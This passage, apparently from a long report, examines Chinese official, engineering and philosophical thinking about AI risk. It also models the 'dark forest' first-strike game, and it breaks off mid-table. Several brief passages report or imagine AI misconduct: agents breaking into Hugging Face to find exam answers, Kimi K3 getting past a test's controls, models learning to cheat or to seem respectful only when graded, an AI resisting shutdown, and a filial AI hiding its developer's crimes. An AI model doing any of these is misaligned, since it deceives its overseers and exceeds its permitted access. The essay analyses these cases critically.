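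Western writers on "human-centred" AI more often start from the individual. The European Union's AI Act pairs "human-centric" AI with fundamental rights, which a person can invoke against a company or a government. Suppose an AI that allocates hospital beds cuts the average wait by a day but keeps moving patients from one ethnic minority to the back of the queue. An official could call the system people-centred because the public as a whole gains, but in the EU those patients could still sue.

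China's 2021 personal data law lets people, including such patients, ask for an explanation of an important automated decision and refuse one made by an algorithm alone. But if an individual and the authorities disagree about what serves the people, the Party decides.

The subject that needs protecting can also be a whole civilisation. In *人工智能时代的中华文化主体性*, published in the Central Party School's newspaper, Zhang Yichun (2026) discusses the "subjecthood" of Chinese culture. The leading models are trained mostly on English text, so Zhang fears that Chinese culture will be missing from their knowledge and recommendations. This could happen even if every Chinese user were happy with the answers.

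### Xi at the World AI Conference

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. He asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. He then proposed open cooperation on innovation, safe and controllable AI, respect for different civilisations, and better global governance. Xinhua summarised his position as wanting AI to be humanity's "trusted tool". People's Daily's *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He probably meant only that China wants speed and safety together, not that AI, like a horse and unlike a tool, could have a will of its own.

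Specialists paid more attention to his reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise within the AI system, such as from a flaw in a model's design, while secondary risks arise from its use, such as mass job losses caused by a model that works properly. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies suggests that the distinction may show concern about unpredictable models. The speech also included Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. In January he had raised that risk for future technologies in general. However, Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it.

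Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to mention it briefly near the end. Lu's explanation doesn't require any change in doctrine. Lu thinks the leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to care as the gap closed.

### Two essays in *Qiushi*

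*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, had published Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool", 2026) the day before. Wen warned against people who think algorithms should run business, society and the design of institutions, and traced this idea to a Western habit of judging everything by efficiency. Marx, by contrast, saw machines as extensions of human powers that should never become powers over people.

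Wen is most specific about how people might stop being subjects. They may describe their own growth in terms of "parameters", mistake a user profile for a person, and calculate the return on their friendships. Worse, AI may come to distribute information, resources and opportunities by rules that ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge. Wen's remedies are clearer laws, ethical review from research to use, penalties for companies that abuse the technology, and better public education. These would help against a biased bed-allocation system, but only ethical review at the research stage would do much about a model that deceives its developers.

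One of Wen's central sentences is nearly identical to one in Yang's article of five weeks earlier. Both insist that AI is still materialised labour and an extension of human intelligence, however clever the algorithms or huge the computing clusters. Party writers often reuse approved wording, so the sentence probably reflects a settled line. Arcesati suggests that, if the essay is taken at face value, the Party is moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes people's judgement and power as well as command over the machine.

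*Qiushi* published a much more alarming essay on 16 November. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

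The journal's other articles support the cautious reading. On the same day it ran *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* (2026) by Zhou Guoping, a popular philosopher who considers AI a machine and not a new species. He doubts that AI will ever be conscious or care about truth. He writes that an AI in Galileo's time would have repeated the consensus that the sun goes round the Earth and found Galileo guilty. The editors would probably not have printed such a calm essay that day if the leadership had just adopted a new line on extinction. The two articles don't flatly contradict each other, since an AI needn't be conscious to pursue a goal that nobody intended. But Zhou Guoping also says that AI's moral direction results from how people operate it, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that develops its own goals.

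The warning was not entirely new, either. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried extracts from a *People's Daily* interview in which the scientist Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first. The expanded AI Safety Governance Framework of 2025 had already described a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. The main change in November was the standing of the publication.

The translation of *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) as "intelligence explosion" is also open to dispute. *Baofa* means an eruption or outbreak, and can also describe a boom in an industry. The usual word for an explosion is *baozha*. Some Chinese readers therefore prefer "intelligence burst", which could mean any rapid progress, not only runaway self-improvement. The choice affects how sudden the danger sounds, but on either translation the essay warns of AI with unexpected goals that threatens human survival.

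### Communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*

Some engineers use the same vocabulary without being told to, including Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose September 2026 essay Zhang translates in part. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run efficiently on its chips, and expects AI to write them as well as Liu does within six months to a year.

Liu thought society might go to one of two extremes, "communism, or Cyberpunk 2077". The second is a video game set in a city that corporations dominate. Under communism, AI would liberate the productive forces and everyone would live much better. Liu stopped there, worried that more wouldn't get past the censors. In the other future, a few technology companies would hold most of the resources, and a tiny minority would use the best AI to approach "machine ascension" while everyone else made do with weak versions.

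Liu's argument for staying at DeepSeek depends on who controls AI. Liu wrote that if the best models are open and cheap, perhaps the world can move a little further from *Cyberpunk 2077*. Liu didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to do this, and compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. According to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), the post drew over 100,000 views in two days. Liu then wrote that the post was never meant to be about disliking Anthropic, and that the views were personal.

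Liu need not be a convinced Marxist to write this way, because anyone who went to school in China can talk about liberating the productive forces. But the essay shows that an engineer with large worries about AI already has a vocabulary for them that doesn't come from effective altruism or longtermism. Liu's colleague Chen Deli also worried about work. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* reports Chen saying at a conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most human jobs within ten to twenty years and that technology companies would have to act as "defenders".

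Liu comes closest to the Western argument when describing the race between labs. Liu argues that slacking off, or even sabotaging a training run, would achieve nothing because other companies' models would improve anyway. Many Western safety researchers say the same about their own labs. But they disagree with Liu's remedy, open release, because it helps against a monopoly but not against a model that people can't control.

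### Do officials act on doctrine?

Chinese leaders' Marxist language may be a poor guide to their decisions on AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how confident leaders felt about the country's technology and how well the economy was doing. The leaders professed Marxism throughout, so it can't explain the swings.

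Sometimes the doctrine seems to add only a slogan. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng recommends subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di calls this "encircling the cities from the countryside", after Mao's strategy in the civil war, but it is otherwise an ordinary plan for winning export markets.

The official case for open models is also commercial. Zhou Li praises them for undermining companies that earn excessive profits by keeping their models closed. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees a chance for China to make the world dependent on its technology while America lacks cheap open alternatives. Both motives could be real, and the doctrine is easy to follow as long as it agrees with the national interest.

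Still, Bequelin (2026) points out in *Shooting the Suns* that the habit of treating science as the engine of national development is much older than the current models. That habit probably limits what officials will consider. Even the *Qiushi* warning about human survival includes no call for developers to slow down, as one would expect from people who equate growing productive forces with progress. But many politicians in Washington also refuse to slow down, for reasons unrelated to Marxism.

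A decision in which doctrine and growth conflict would be better evidence. Zhou Guoping ends his essay with a passage from *Capital* in which Marx looks forward to a "realm of freedom", where people develop their abilities for their own sake, and calls a shorter working day its basic condition. If AI doubled what a worker could produce in a 48-hour week, the government could let her earn the same in 24 hours, or keep her hours the same and double output. Choosing the shorter week would suggest that the leaders meant what they said about Marx, because they would be giving up growth.

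### An AI that nobody directs

The hardest case for the doctrine is an AI that causes harm although nobody told it to. Gu Bochong's *以人驭技* (2026) rules this out by defining AI as a passive tool that can't choose its own direction, and locates good and evil entirely in how people use it. Yang also calls AI a tool but describes machines evolving from "passively executing tools" into active agents that perceive and decide. If machines can do that, the claim that all harm comes from owners and users needs an argument.

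A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website shows that a Party outlet can clearly describe how AI might escape human control. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), Zhong Yan compares the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong explains their behaviour with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up covering the Earth with them. The AI has no malice, but it removes whatever stands in the way of its task. Zhong adds that even if each instruction is safe, hundreds or thousands of small steps can produce results the designers never imagined.

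Zhong then blames the American government, arguing that its market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. This has some basis, because OpenAI had loosened the models' restrictions for the test. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got past a test's controls, so American policy can't be the whole explanation.

In *Capital*, Marx describes a harmful system that nobody directs. Competition forces factory owners to drive their workers hard, whether or not the owners are kind. Liu's account of the race between labs follows the same pattern. Marx's concept of alienation also describes a human creation that escapes human control. An official writer could use both ideas to explain loss of control over AI in Marxist terms.

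The weakness of this argument is its remedy. Marx expected machines to stop dominating workers once the workers owned them together, and Gu likewise wants to turn AI back into a tool that workers jointly control. That could work for the delivery company, where the riders could vote to relax the deadlines. It wouldn't work for a model that had learned to pursue a goal of its own, because changing its owner wouldn't change that goal. The new owners would first have to find out how to control the model, which is the same technical problem OpenAI faces.

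Tang Shiqi (2026), in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, makes the most interesting attempt to connect the two. Tang, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, asks in a provincial Party journal whether people can stay dominant once machines are cleverer than humans. Tang thinks people still have the advantage in intuition, morality and feeling, but leaves open whether that will last. AI learns from what people have written, and people still deceive, rob and fight one another. Until they treat each other better, Tang expects their relationship with AI to be "complicated and dangerous".

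On this view, social relations affect the machine's aims as well as its owner's. That is a Marxist sort of explanation, and it allows for an AI that nobody directs. Alignment researchers would accept part of it, since models pick up bad behaviour from their training data. They would add that a model can also learn to cheat because its training rewards cheating, which could happen even in a society where everyone was kind. The agents that went looking for the answers at Hugging Face may have learned to cheat this way.

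## Confucian, Mohist and Daoist ideas

People use China's moral traditions to explain both why effective altruism didn't catch on there and what Chinese thinkers have in its place. Confucians put family before strangers, so a movement that counts everyone equally might never have appealed to them, but this explains very little about the labs. A scientist who can draw on Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist ideas about living with AI may also not need a philosophy from Oxford such as effective altruism. Some respected scientists and philosophers do apply these traditions to AI, but there is almost no sign that the labs use their work.

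### Graded love

Confucians disagree with effective altruists most clearly about whether everyone's welfare counts the same. They teach that everybody deserves some concern but that a person owes more to parents than to strangers, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* calls "care with distinctions".

The best-known example is in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius (551–479 BCE). A governor tells Confucius about a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his village, upright fathers and sons cover up for each other.

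Mencius, the most influential Confucian after the founder, lived in the fourth century BCE. He taught that a good man is attached to his parents, benevolent towards people in general and merely "sparing" with animals. But he didn't want concern to stop at the family. He thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, with no thought of reward, and that people become good by extending such feelings to others. When a king doubted that he could rule well, Mencius reminded him that he had once spared a terrified ox from sacrifice, and argued that he could show his subjects the same pity. The king should begin by treating the old people in his own family properly, and then do the same for those in other families.

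*Of drowning children near and far I* (2015) notes that Mencius and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer both use the example of a child in danger. Singer, whose article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" helped to inspire effective altruism, argues that anyone who ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond also ought to help a starving child abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. He uses the example to argue for a moral obligation, whereas Mencius used it to show what people naturally feel.

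Walsh (2013), in *Mencius' Jun-zi, Aristotle's Megalopsuchos, & Moral Demands to Help the Global Poor*, argues that Mencius asks about as much of people as Peter Singer does. Mencius said that a king who eats well while his people starve is like a murderer, and that a good man puts the hungry first. But he was mostly advising kings about their own subjects, so we would need a further argument to conclude that a programmer has a duty to strangers in Malawi.

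Confucians also care about the future, but mainly about their own family line. Mencius called having no descendants the worst way to fail one's parents. This duty gives people a reason to want grandchildren, but little reason to plan for people living a million years from now.

### Mozi's impartial care

The Mohists, an ancient Chinese school, taught something close to effective altruism. Their founder, Mozi, was active in the later fifth century BCE. They judged actions and customs by whether these benefited "all the world", and by benefit they meant wealth, a large population and social order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* calls this the earliest form of consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences.

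The Mohists are best known for *jian ai*, or impartial care (some translators prefer "inclusive care"). Mozi blamed war and robbery on people who care only about their own side. He argued that rulers would not attack other states if they cared about them as they do about their own.

In *Mohism, Ruism, and Effective Altruism*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, collects parallels between Mohism and effective altruism. Mozi listed the world's greatest harms and looked for their common cause. He counted a hundred murders as a hundred times as bad as one, and told a follower to work on whatever a country most needed. He also condemned concerts and grand funerals because the money could have fed people.

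Kokotajlo, who says he has no expertise in Chinese philosophy, also lists differences. The Mohists were militant, believed in ghosts, and wanted everyone to adopt the moral standards of their superiors. Their support for a larger population resembles longtermism, but they may have wanted it only because it helped a state defend itself. Still, Mozi was an obvious starting point when Todd asked what MacAskill would have written if he were Chinese.

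### Mencius's reply

Mencius complained that the ideas of Mozi and the egoist Yang Zhu filled the world. He said that Mozi's impartial care meant having no father, and that people without fathers or rulers were animals.

Mencius made a better argument against Yi Zhi, a Mohist who had buried his parents lavishly although Mozi recommended cheap funerals. Yi Zhi said that care has no degrees but that people should start with their parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really felt the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for his own nephew. He said that Heaven gives living things one root and that Yi Zhi had given them two. The notes to *Episode 28 of This Is the Way*, a philosophy podcast, include the exchange.

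Scholars still disagree about what the two roots are. On one reading, a root is a source of moral motivation. Mencius recognised only one, natural affection, which begins in the family and can grow. Yi Zhi had that affection but also held the doctrine that everyone matters equally, so he would be torn whenever his nephew and the neighbour's baby both needed him.

This is a good objection to expecting people to feel the same about everyone. It is weaker against the claim that everyone matters equally, because people often accept principles that conflict with their feelings. If a judge's son steals, she can love him and still agree that he deserves the same sentence as any other thief.

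Mozi's argument also has a gap. He compared impartial care with caring nothing for outsiders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Mohists never seriously considered the Confucian alternative of caring about everyone, but to different degrees. A ruler who loved his own state most but cared somewhat about its neighbours might not start wars either.

### 35,000 yuan

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou has saved 35,000 yuan, or about $5,000. Her mother needs a knee operation that insurance won't cover. The same money would save a child's life in another country if she spent it on bed nets.

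A strict maximiser would buy the nets, because saving a life matters more than repairing a knee, but few effective altruists live like that. If the engineer earns 400,000 yuan a year and has taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of her income, she owes charity 40,000 yuan and can pay for the operation out of the rest.

Mencius would tell a woman to pay for her mother's operation. On Walsh's reading, he would also expect her to give a good deal to poor strangers once her mother could walk.

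Mozi would probably pay for the operation too, although Mencius accused him of denying the special regard owed to a father. The Mohists thought a good society needs devoted sons, and later Mohists taught people to care equally about everyone but do more for those close to them.

The Mohists and Confucians disagreed about funerals. If the mother has died and the engineer wants to spend the money on a grander burial, Mozi and the maximiser would both call it a waste while other people are hungry. Mencius would disagree with them. When a student told him that the wood he had chosen for his mother's coffin seemed too fine, Mencius replied that a gentleman wouldn't skimp on his parents for all the world.

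### How much this explains

Effective altruism developed among people who mostly don't share its ethics. Most people in Britain and America would also pay for the operation. Western philosophers defend putting family first too, as *The Order of Charity* does with religious ideas about charity and love of neighbour. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, most of them in Western countries, only about three in ten accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

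Chinese tradition may make people less receptive to effective altruism rather than closed to it. *Love's Extension* finds that classical Confucian ethics seems to lack a developed theory of impartiality, whereas Western readers have Christian and utilitarian ones to draw on. But a small movement needs few converts. To use invented figures, if one American in 50,000 were a committed effective altruist, the United States would have about 7,000. If tradition made Chinese people a tenth as receptive, China would still have about 2,800, enough to staff several institutes.

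Effective altruists have run groups in Hong Kong and Singapore, where Confucian ideas about family are strong. This suggests that tradition isn't the main obstacle on the mainland, which differs from both places in its laws and in how much English people speak.

It is also unclear how Confucian young Chinese engineers are. Schoolchildren memorised the classics for centuries, but today's students read excerpts in literature lessons. Lao Mein, the Chinese critic on LessWrong, said most Chinese people find altruism naive. Mencius's complaint was different, since he thought good people grow into helping strangers.

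Nor does graded love give anyone a reason to ignore AI risk, since an AI that killed everyone would kill the engineer's mother too.

Schwitzgebel (2025) suggests a way to argue for helping strangers in Mencius's terms. While the Golden Rule starts from self-concern and asks people to treat others as they would like to be treated, Mencius starts from concern for people nearby. Someone who would help a sister learns to help a stranger for the same reason. Organisers in China could have used this argument, but it wouldn't have got them a supervisory unit.

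### Song Bing's philosophers

Song Bing directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that helped with the Venice dialogue on AI safety. The institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes a workshop with sixteen speakers at its Peking University centre. Philosophers questioned AI scientists, who gave technical answers. Song (2021) then collected essays by nine Chinese philosophers in a book. The Berggruen Institute's chapter list includes Robin Wang's "Can Machines Flow Like Dao?" and an essay by Gai Fei on AI and the Daoist religion.

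In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song gives three reasons why Chinese philosophers have panicked less than Western ones about existential risk. First, none of the three main traditions puts humans at the top of the universe. Daoists already believe in immortals, so AI could be another kind of super-being, and some Confucian and Daoist scholars have considered treating it as a companion or friend. Second, the ancient *I Ching*, which influenced both Confucianism and Daoism, teaches that everything constantly changes, so uncertainty seems normal. Third, all three traditions ask people to start by improving themselves, which implies that only ethical people can build ethical AI.

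Song argues that AI isn't a natural development, so people should guide it, and sometimes suppress it, out of respect for natural ways of life.

Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that look after the elderly threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. The philosopher Roger Ames reads Confucian ethics as an ethics of roles, in which being someone's son is part of who a man is. On this reading, a robot that lifts, washes and feeds a father still can't take the son's place. Confucius said that feeding one's parents isn't enough without respect, and that the look on the child's face matters. A designer who agreed might build a robot that lifts the father but leaves dinner and conversation to the son.

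This is useful advice about robots in the home, but Song's reasons for calm are less convincing. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, a translator of the *I Ching*, who wrote that "there is no situation without a way out", but extinction is such a situation. Song also says that many of these philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people, which would by itself explain their calm. As for self-improvement, a model can learn to cheat however kind its makers are.

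Other Chinese philosophers are worried about AI. In *What's left for us after AI?*, Bertrand (2026) quotes Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as saying that trying to make AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". Tang Shiqi's worry about what AI learns from people would be one reason to agree. Liu Yongmou of Renmin University worries more about people becoming like machines. An old gardener in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, has a similar worry. He carries water by the jar and refuses a labour-saving device because he thinks people who use machines end up with a "machine-heart" that is always calculating. If he is right, AI could harm its users in this way even if it were otherwise perfectly safe.

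Buddhists teach compassion for all sentient beings, an ideal that doesn't begin with family. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) turns this into a proposal for alignment, with four principles for AI systems: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. Emptiness here would roughly mean that a model treats none of its goals as fixed, which might make it less likely to pursue one of them to disaster. But an AI with boundless care might decide that humans are the problem because they kill billions of animals a year for food.

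### Zeng Yi's moral AI

Zeng Yi, the scientist who warned the United Nations about extinction, has the most detailed plan. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* describes his early Harmonious AI Principles, which included privacy for AI and no human bias against machines. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, offer three models for a future AI: the Confucian exemplary person, the Daoist "man of pure soul" and the Buddha.

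*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts a teaching of the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) to criticize current AI training. In their account, an AI has neither good nor evil in it before training, and human data puts in both. Developers then use human feedback to teach it to tell them apart, but Zeng and colleagues think it can't truly know the difference, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self, which it lacks.

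They therefore want AI to develop morality in roughly this order:

1. It perceives its own body and learns what its actions cause.
2. It distinguishes itself from others and works out what they think and want.
3. It uses its own experience to feel for them.
4. It begins to act unselfishly and develops moral intuitions.
5. It reasons about moral questions.

Zeng's laboratory has worked mostly on the early steps. Its robots have recognised themselves in mirrors, and one of its models reproduces the rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. A robot could pass all of these narrow tests without caring about anyone.

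Zeng and colleagues admit that an AI good at reading minds would also be good at deceiving people, so they supplement empathy with automated tests for bad values, fixed red lines and a final human decision. They want all this in place while AI is still controllable. In the *People's Daily* interview that *China Daily* excerpted, Zeng also asked what would happen if a superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent", and said it was better to slow down.

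Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. The most unusual part of their plan is "co-alignment", the idea that human values will have to change so that people and the superintelligence can live together.

A sense of self could make AI more dangerous, though. A system that values its own existence has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off. Co-alignment also makes failure harder to recognise. If an AI wanted half the world's electricity and people came to accept that, their values might have matured, or the AI might have manipulated them. The red lines and the final human decision would help only as long as people could enforce them.

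### Can engineers train filial respect?

If people are in some sense the parents of AI, a Confucian might hope that AI will respect them even after it surpasses them. Cowhig reports a warning, apparently from DeepSeek's chatbot, that filial piety and the kindness to humans that would follow from it probably can't be implanted in AI. The doubt is reasonable, though a chatbot's answer isn't the company's position.

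A model that engineers reward for respectful answers may learn only to seem respectful when someone is grading it. Confucius drew much the same distinction between outward behavior and real respect when he spoke of people who feed their parents without respecting them.

Mencius would probably be pessimistic about whether a language model could become good. He thought that virtue grows from feelings people are born with, which he compared to sprouts, and a model has no childhood or parents. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, might be more hopeful. He thought human nature was bad and that people become good through deliberate training, much as a craftsman straightens warped wood. But Xunzi's students could learn for themselves why they should be good, and nobody knows whether a model can.

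Zeng and colleagues trace morality to the care that mammals give their young. This explains parents' care for their children better than children's care for their parents, who can no longer pass on genes however well they are looked after. Confucians may have taught filial piety so insistently because it comes less naturally.

Even a truly filial AI could be a problem. Confucius said that in his village, a good son covers up for a father who steals a sheep. An AI that regarded its developer as its father might hide the developer's crimes from the police, or hide a dangerous flaw in another of the developer's models from the public. Xunzi wanted children to do what is right rather than obey a father who is wrong, which would be safer in such cases. But an AI that follows its own idea of what is right may also disobey legitimate instructions because its judgment is mistaken.

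### Influence on the labs

*China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version* (Lo, 2026) praises Chinese officials and bosses for feeling responsible for citizens and workers. "Confucian" is the columnist's label, and an official who fears mass unemployment has reason enough to protect workers without any Confucian influence.

Zeng's co-alignment paper lists no affiliations with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba. Zeng and his co-authors work mainly at public institutes and universities, though one lists a smaller company, Wenge Technology. A Beijing government science programme funded the work. Zhu Songchun, who wants "to set a heart for machines", can try this at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which he heads, but it is a research institute, not one of the four main labs.

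Philosophers and AI scientists met at the Peking University workshop, but there is no public sign that any of the four labs has chosen its training data, rewards or safety tests because of Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist ideas. Labs may use such ideas privately, and models trained on a lot of Chinese text will absorb some of them anyway.

If the philosophers do influence the labs, it may be through technical standards, which engineers have to read even if they never read philosophy. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists Liu Yongmou as a contributor alongside Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute.

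## The Three-Body Problem and the dark forest

Chinese engineers are much more likely to have read Liu Cixin's novels than a philosopher's essay on AI. His science fiction trilogy, which begins with *The Three-Body Problem*, contains an argument that a civilisation should hide, and destroy any other civilisation it finds. Foreigners often use this "dark forest" theory to explain Chinese thinking. But several of its assumptions don't hold for AI, and there are few documented cases of Chinese AI researchers using it.

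### An engineer's bestseller

Liu wrote the first book while working as an engineer at a power station in the mountains of Shanxi province, where he had long looked after the computers (Omori, 2019, *劉慈欣『三体』と人列コンピュータ*). A magazine serialised it in 2006, and the sequels, *The Dark Forest* and *Death's End*, followed in 2008 and 2010. Omori puts sales of the Chinese editions at over 21 million by 2019, after praise from Barack Obama and Mark Zuckerberg had made the books more popular in China. *Liu Cixin dissects the popularity of his epic work* (Yang, 2025) gives a figure of over 6 million copies worldwide in 23 languages, presumably for the translations.

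Chinese founders took to the trilogy early. Lei Jun of Xiaomi recommended it for planning company strategy. In *Death's End*, an alien weapon flattens the solar system into two dimensions, and Chinese businesspeople now call it a "dimension-reduction strike" (*jiangwei daji*) when a company with far better technology enters a backward industry.

In the story, an astrophysicist who lost faith in humanity during the Cultural Revolution reveals Earth's existence to the Trisolarans, who set out to conquer it. A sociologist, Luo Ji, works out why the universe is quiet and uses the answer to hold them off. Smith (2024) enjoys the novels but thinks Luo Ji's theory makes little sense. *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* quotes the theory's central image, in which each civilisation is "an armed hunter stalking through the trees like a ghost".

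### From two axioms to a first strike

Luo Ji starts from two axioms of what the novel calls "cosmic sociology" and adds two further ideas. His reasoning runs like this:

1. Survival is a civilisation's first need.
2. Civilisations keep expanding, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so they will eventually compete for it.
3. Two civilisations light-years apart can't tell whether the other is friendly. Even if both are, neither knows whether the other believes it, or what the other thinks it believes. This is the "chain of suspicion".
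4. A backward civilisation may overtake an advanced one in less time than a message takes to pass between them, so its weakness today is no comfort. This is the "technological explosion".
5. A civilisation that finds another should therefore destroy it at once, and should avoid giving away its own position.

By this reasoning, a civilisation should strike if the chance that its neighbour turns hostile and destroys it, multiplied by the loss, exceeds what it would lose by striking.

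Suppose a civilisation values its survival at 1,000,000 units and loses 1,000 units by launching a strike. If there is a 1% chance that its neighbour will one day destroy it, waiting carries an expected loss of 10,000 units, ten times the loss from striking. Striking is the better choice whenever that chance is above 0.1%, or above zero if the civilisation values survival infinitely more than anything else.

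### When strikes can fail

The rule assumes that a strike always works. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) drops that assumption and checks the resulting proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. In Ou's model, every strike has the same chance of success, *q*. If a strike fails, the target knows who attacked and strikes back.

Write *r* for the chance that the neighbour will strike, *M* for the loss from extinction and *K* for the cost of a strike. Waiting then costs *rqM* on average, while striking costs *(1 − q)qM + K*. So striking first is better only if

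*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

With the same loss and cost as before, the threshold rises quickly as strikes become less reliable.

| Chance that a strike succeeds | Strike only if the neighbour's chance of striking exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10.1% |
| 70% | 30.1% |
| 50% | 50.2% |

Valuing survival more highly hardly changes these thresholds, because a failed strike puts survival at risk too. If strikes work 90% of the time, even an enormous *M* only lowers the threshold to 10%.

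The chain of suspicion is also weaker than it looks. Suppose 10% of civilisations are hostile and will strike regardless, while the other 90% might strike out of fear. If their chance of striking equals the estimated danger, the estimate climbs from 10% to 19%, then to 27%, and eventually to certainty. But this requires some friendly civilisations to attack even when the estimated danger is low. If strikes work 70% of the time, a friendly civilisation attacks only if it puts the danger at about 30% or more. The estimate starts at 10%, so no friendly civilisation attacks and the estimate doesn't rise.

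But expectations can be self-fulfilling. In the same example, if every friendly civilisation expects the others to strike, they all will. A civilisation that has no idea what a friendly neighbour will do, and gives even odds that it will attack, faces a total risk of attack of 55%, well over 30%, so it should strike. Ou proves that if 10% of civilisations are hostile, striking is the safer bet in this sense whenever strikes work more than 45% of the time.

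Hiding requires much weaker assumptions. It makes sense if some civilisations are hostile, broadcasting makes them more likely to find you, and extinction is bad enough. In Ou's simulation of civilisations that inherit their strategies, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5%. Unprovoked strikes by friendly civilisations also nearly vanished, mostly because the civilisations they found hadn't yet found them.

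In a second simulation, civilisations could grow and reason about the danger. Friendly ones struck 68% of the neighbours they found that were at most a fifth of their size, but only 1% of their equals and none that were larger. When Ou made strikes a hundred times more expensive, the share of all finds that ended in such a strike fell from 36% to 1%. Ou chose the settings, so these figures illustrate the theory but are not evidence about real aliens.

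### Four ways out of the forest

In the simpler case, strikes always work, the neighbour has a 1% chance of turning hostile, and waiting carries a loss of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a strike. Small changes can still reverse the decision.

**Communication.** A promise of peace proves nothing, since hostile civilisations would make it too. A gesture that requires a real sacrifice, such as giving up weapons for good, can be stronger evidence. If every friendly civilisation makes the gesture but only one hostile civilisation in twenty does, the chance that a neighbour who makes it is hostile falls from 1% to about 0.05%. The expected loss from waiting is now about 500, so the civilisation should wait.

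If a third civilisation might see the strike and has a 2% chance of destroying the striker, the expected loss from striking rises from 1,000 to 21,000. Waiting is better if that chance is above 0.9%.

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the decision whether to strike and found that ten assume everyone knows who the players are. Dam's model allows for unseen parties that might attack, help or punish. In one example, a civilisation has a neighbour that is certain to attack. Its expected survival is 2.63 out of three periods if it strikes the neighbour and 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is reliably the better choice only if the chance that an unseen party intervenes is 44.5% or less. With two hundred further periods instead of two, that limit falls to 3.9%.

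The same kind of limit applies to any argument for doing nothing, so Dam's result doesn't favour peace. A strike could even save the civilisation that launches it, by provoking a weak attacker whose attack leads a stronger one to look for a better target. The philosophers Jebari and Asker, whom Dam cites, are more hopeful about unseen neighbours. They argue that finding one civilisation suggests there are many, and that something must be keeping them from attacking.

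Suppose two neighbouring civilisations interact repeatedly. Each gets 3 units a round when both hold back and 1 when both strike, while one that strikes a neighbour that holds back gets 5. If each would answer a single strike by striking forever, holding back is better for any civilisation that values the next round at least half as much as this one. At a discount of 1% a year, a round could last about 70 years, so civilisations up to 35 light-years apart could keep the peace, but only if both would survive the first strike.

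A neighbour that can retaliate even after losing has the same effect as a dangerous witness. Luo Ji uses this by threatening to reveal the Trisolarans' position to the rest of the universe. Position Papers' *Glimpsing truths in the three-body problem* notes that Earth then holds off the invaders for a time through mutually assured destruction. The peace ends when Luo Ji hands over to a successor whom the Trisolarans correctly expect not to carry out the threat.

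The dark forest is only one situation in Liu's trilogy, and his characters spend decades under deterrence instead. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) models survival and deterrence as separate games.

### Three uses for AI

People apply the theory to AI in three different settings, and the assumptions fit each of them differently.

| Assumption | People and a superintelligence | Two states racing to build one | AI agents meeting online |
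| --- | --- | --- | --- |
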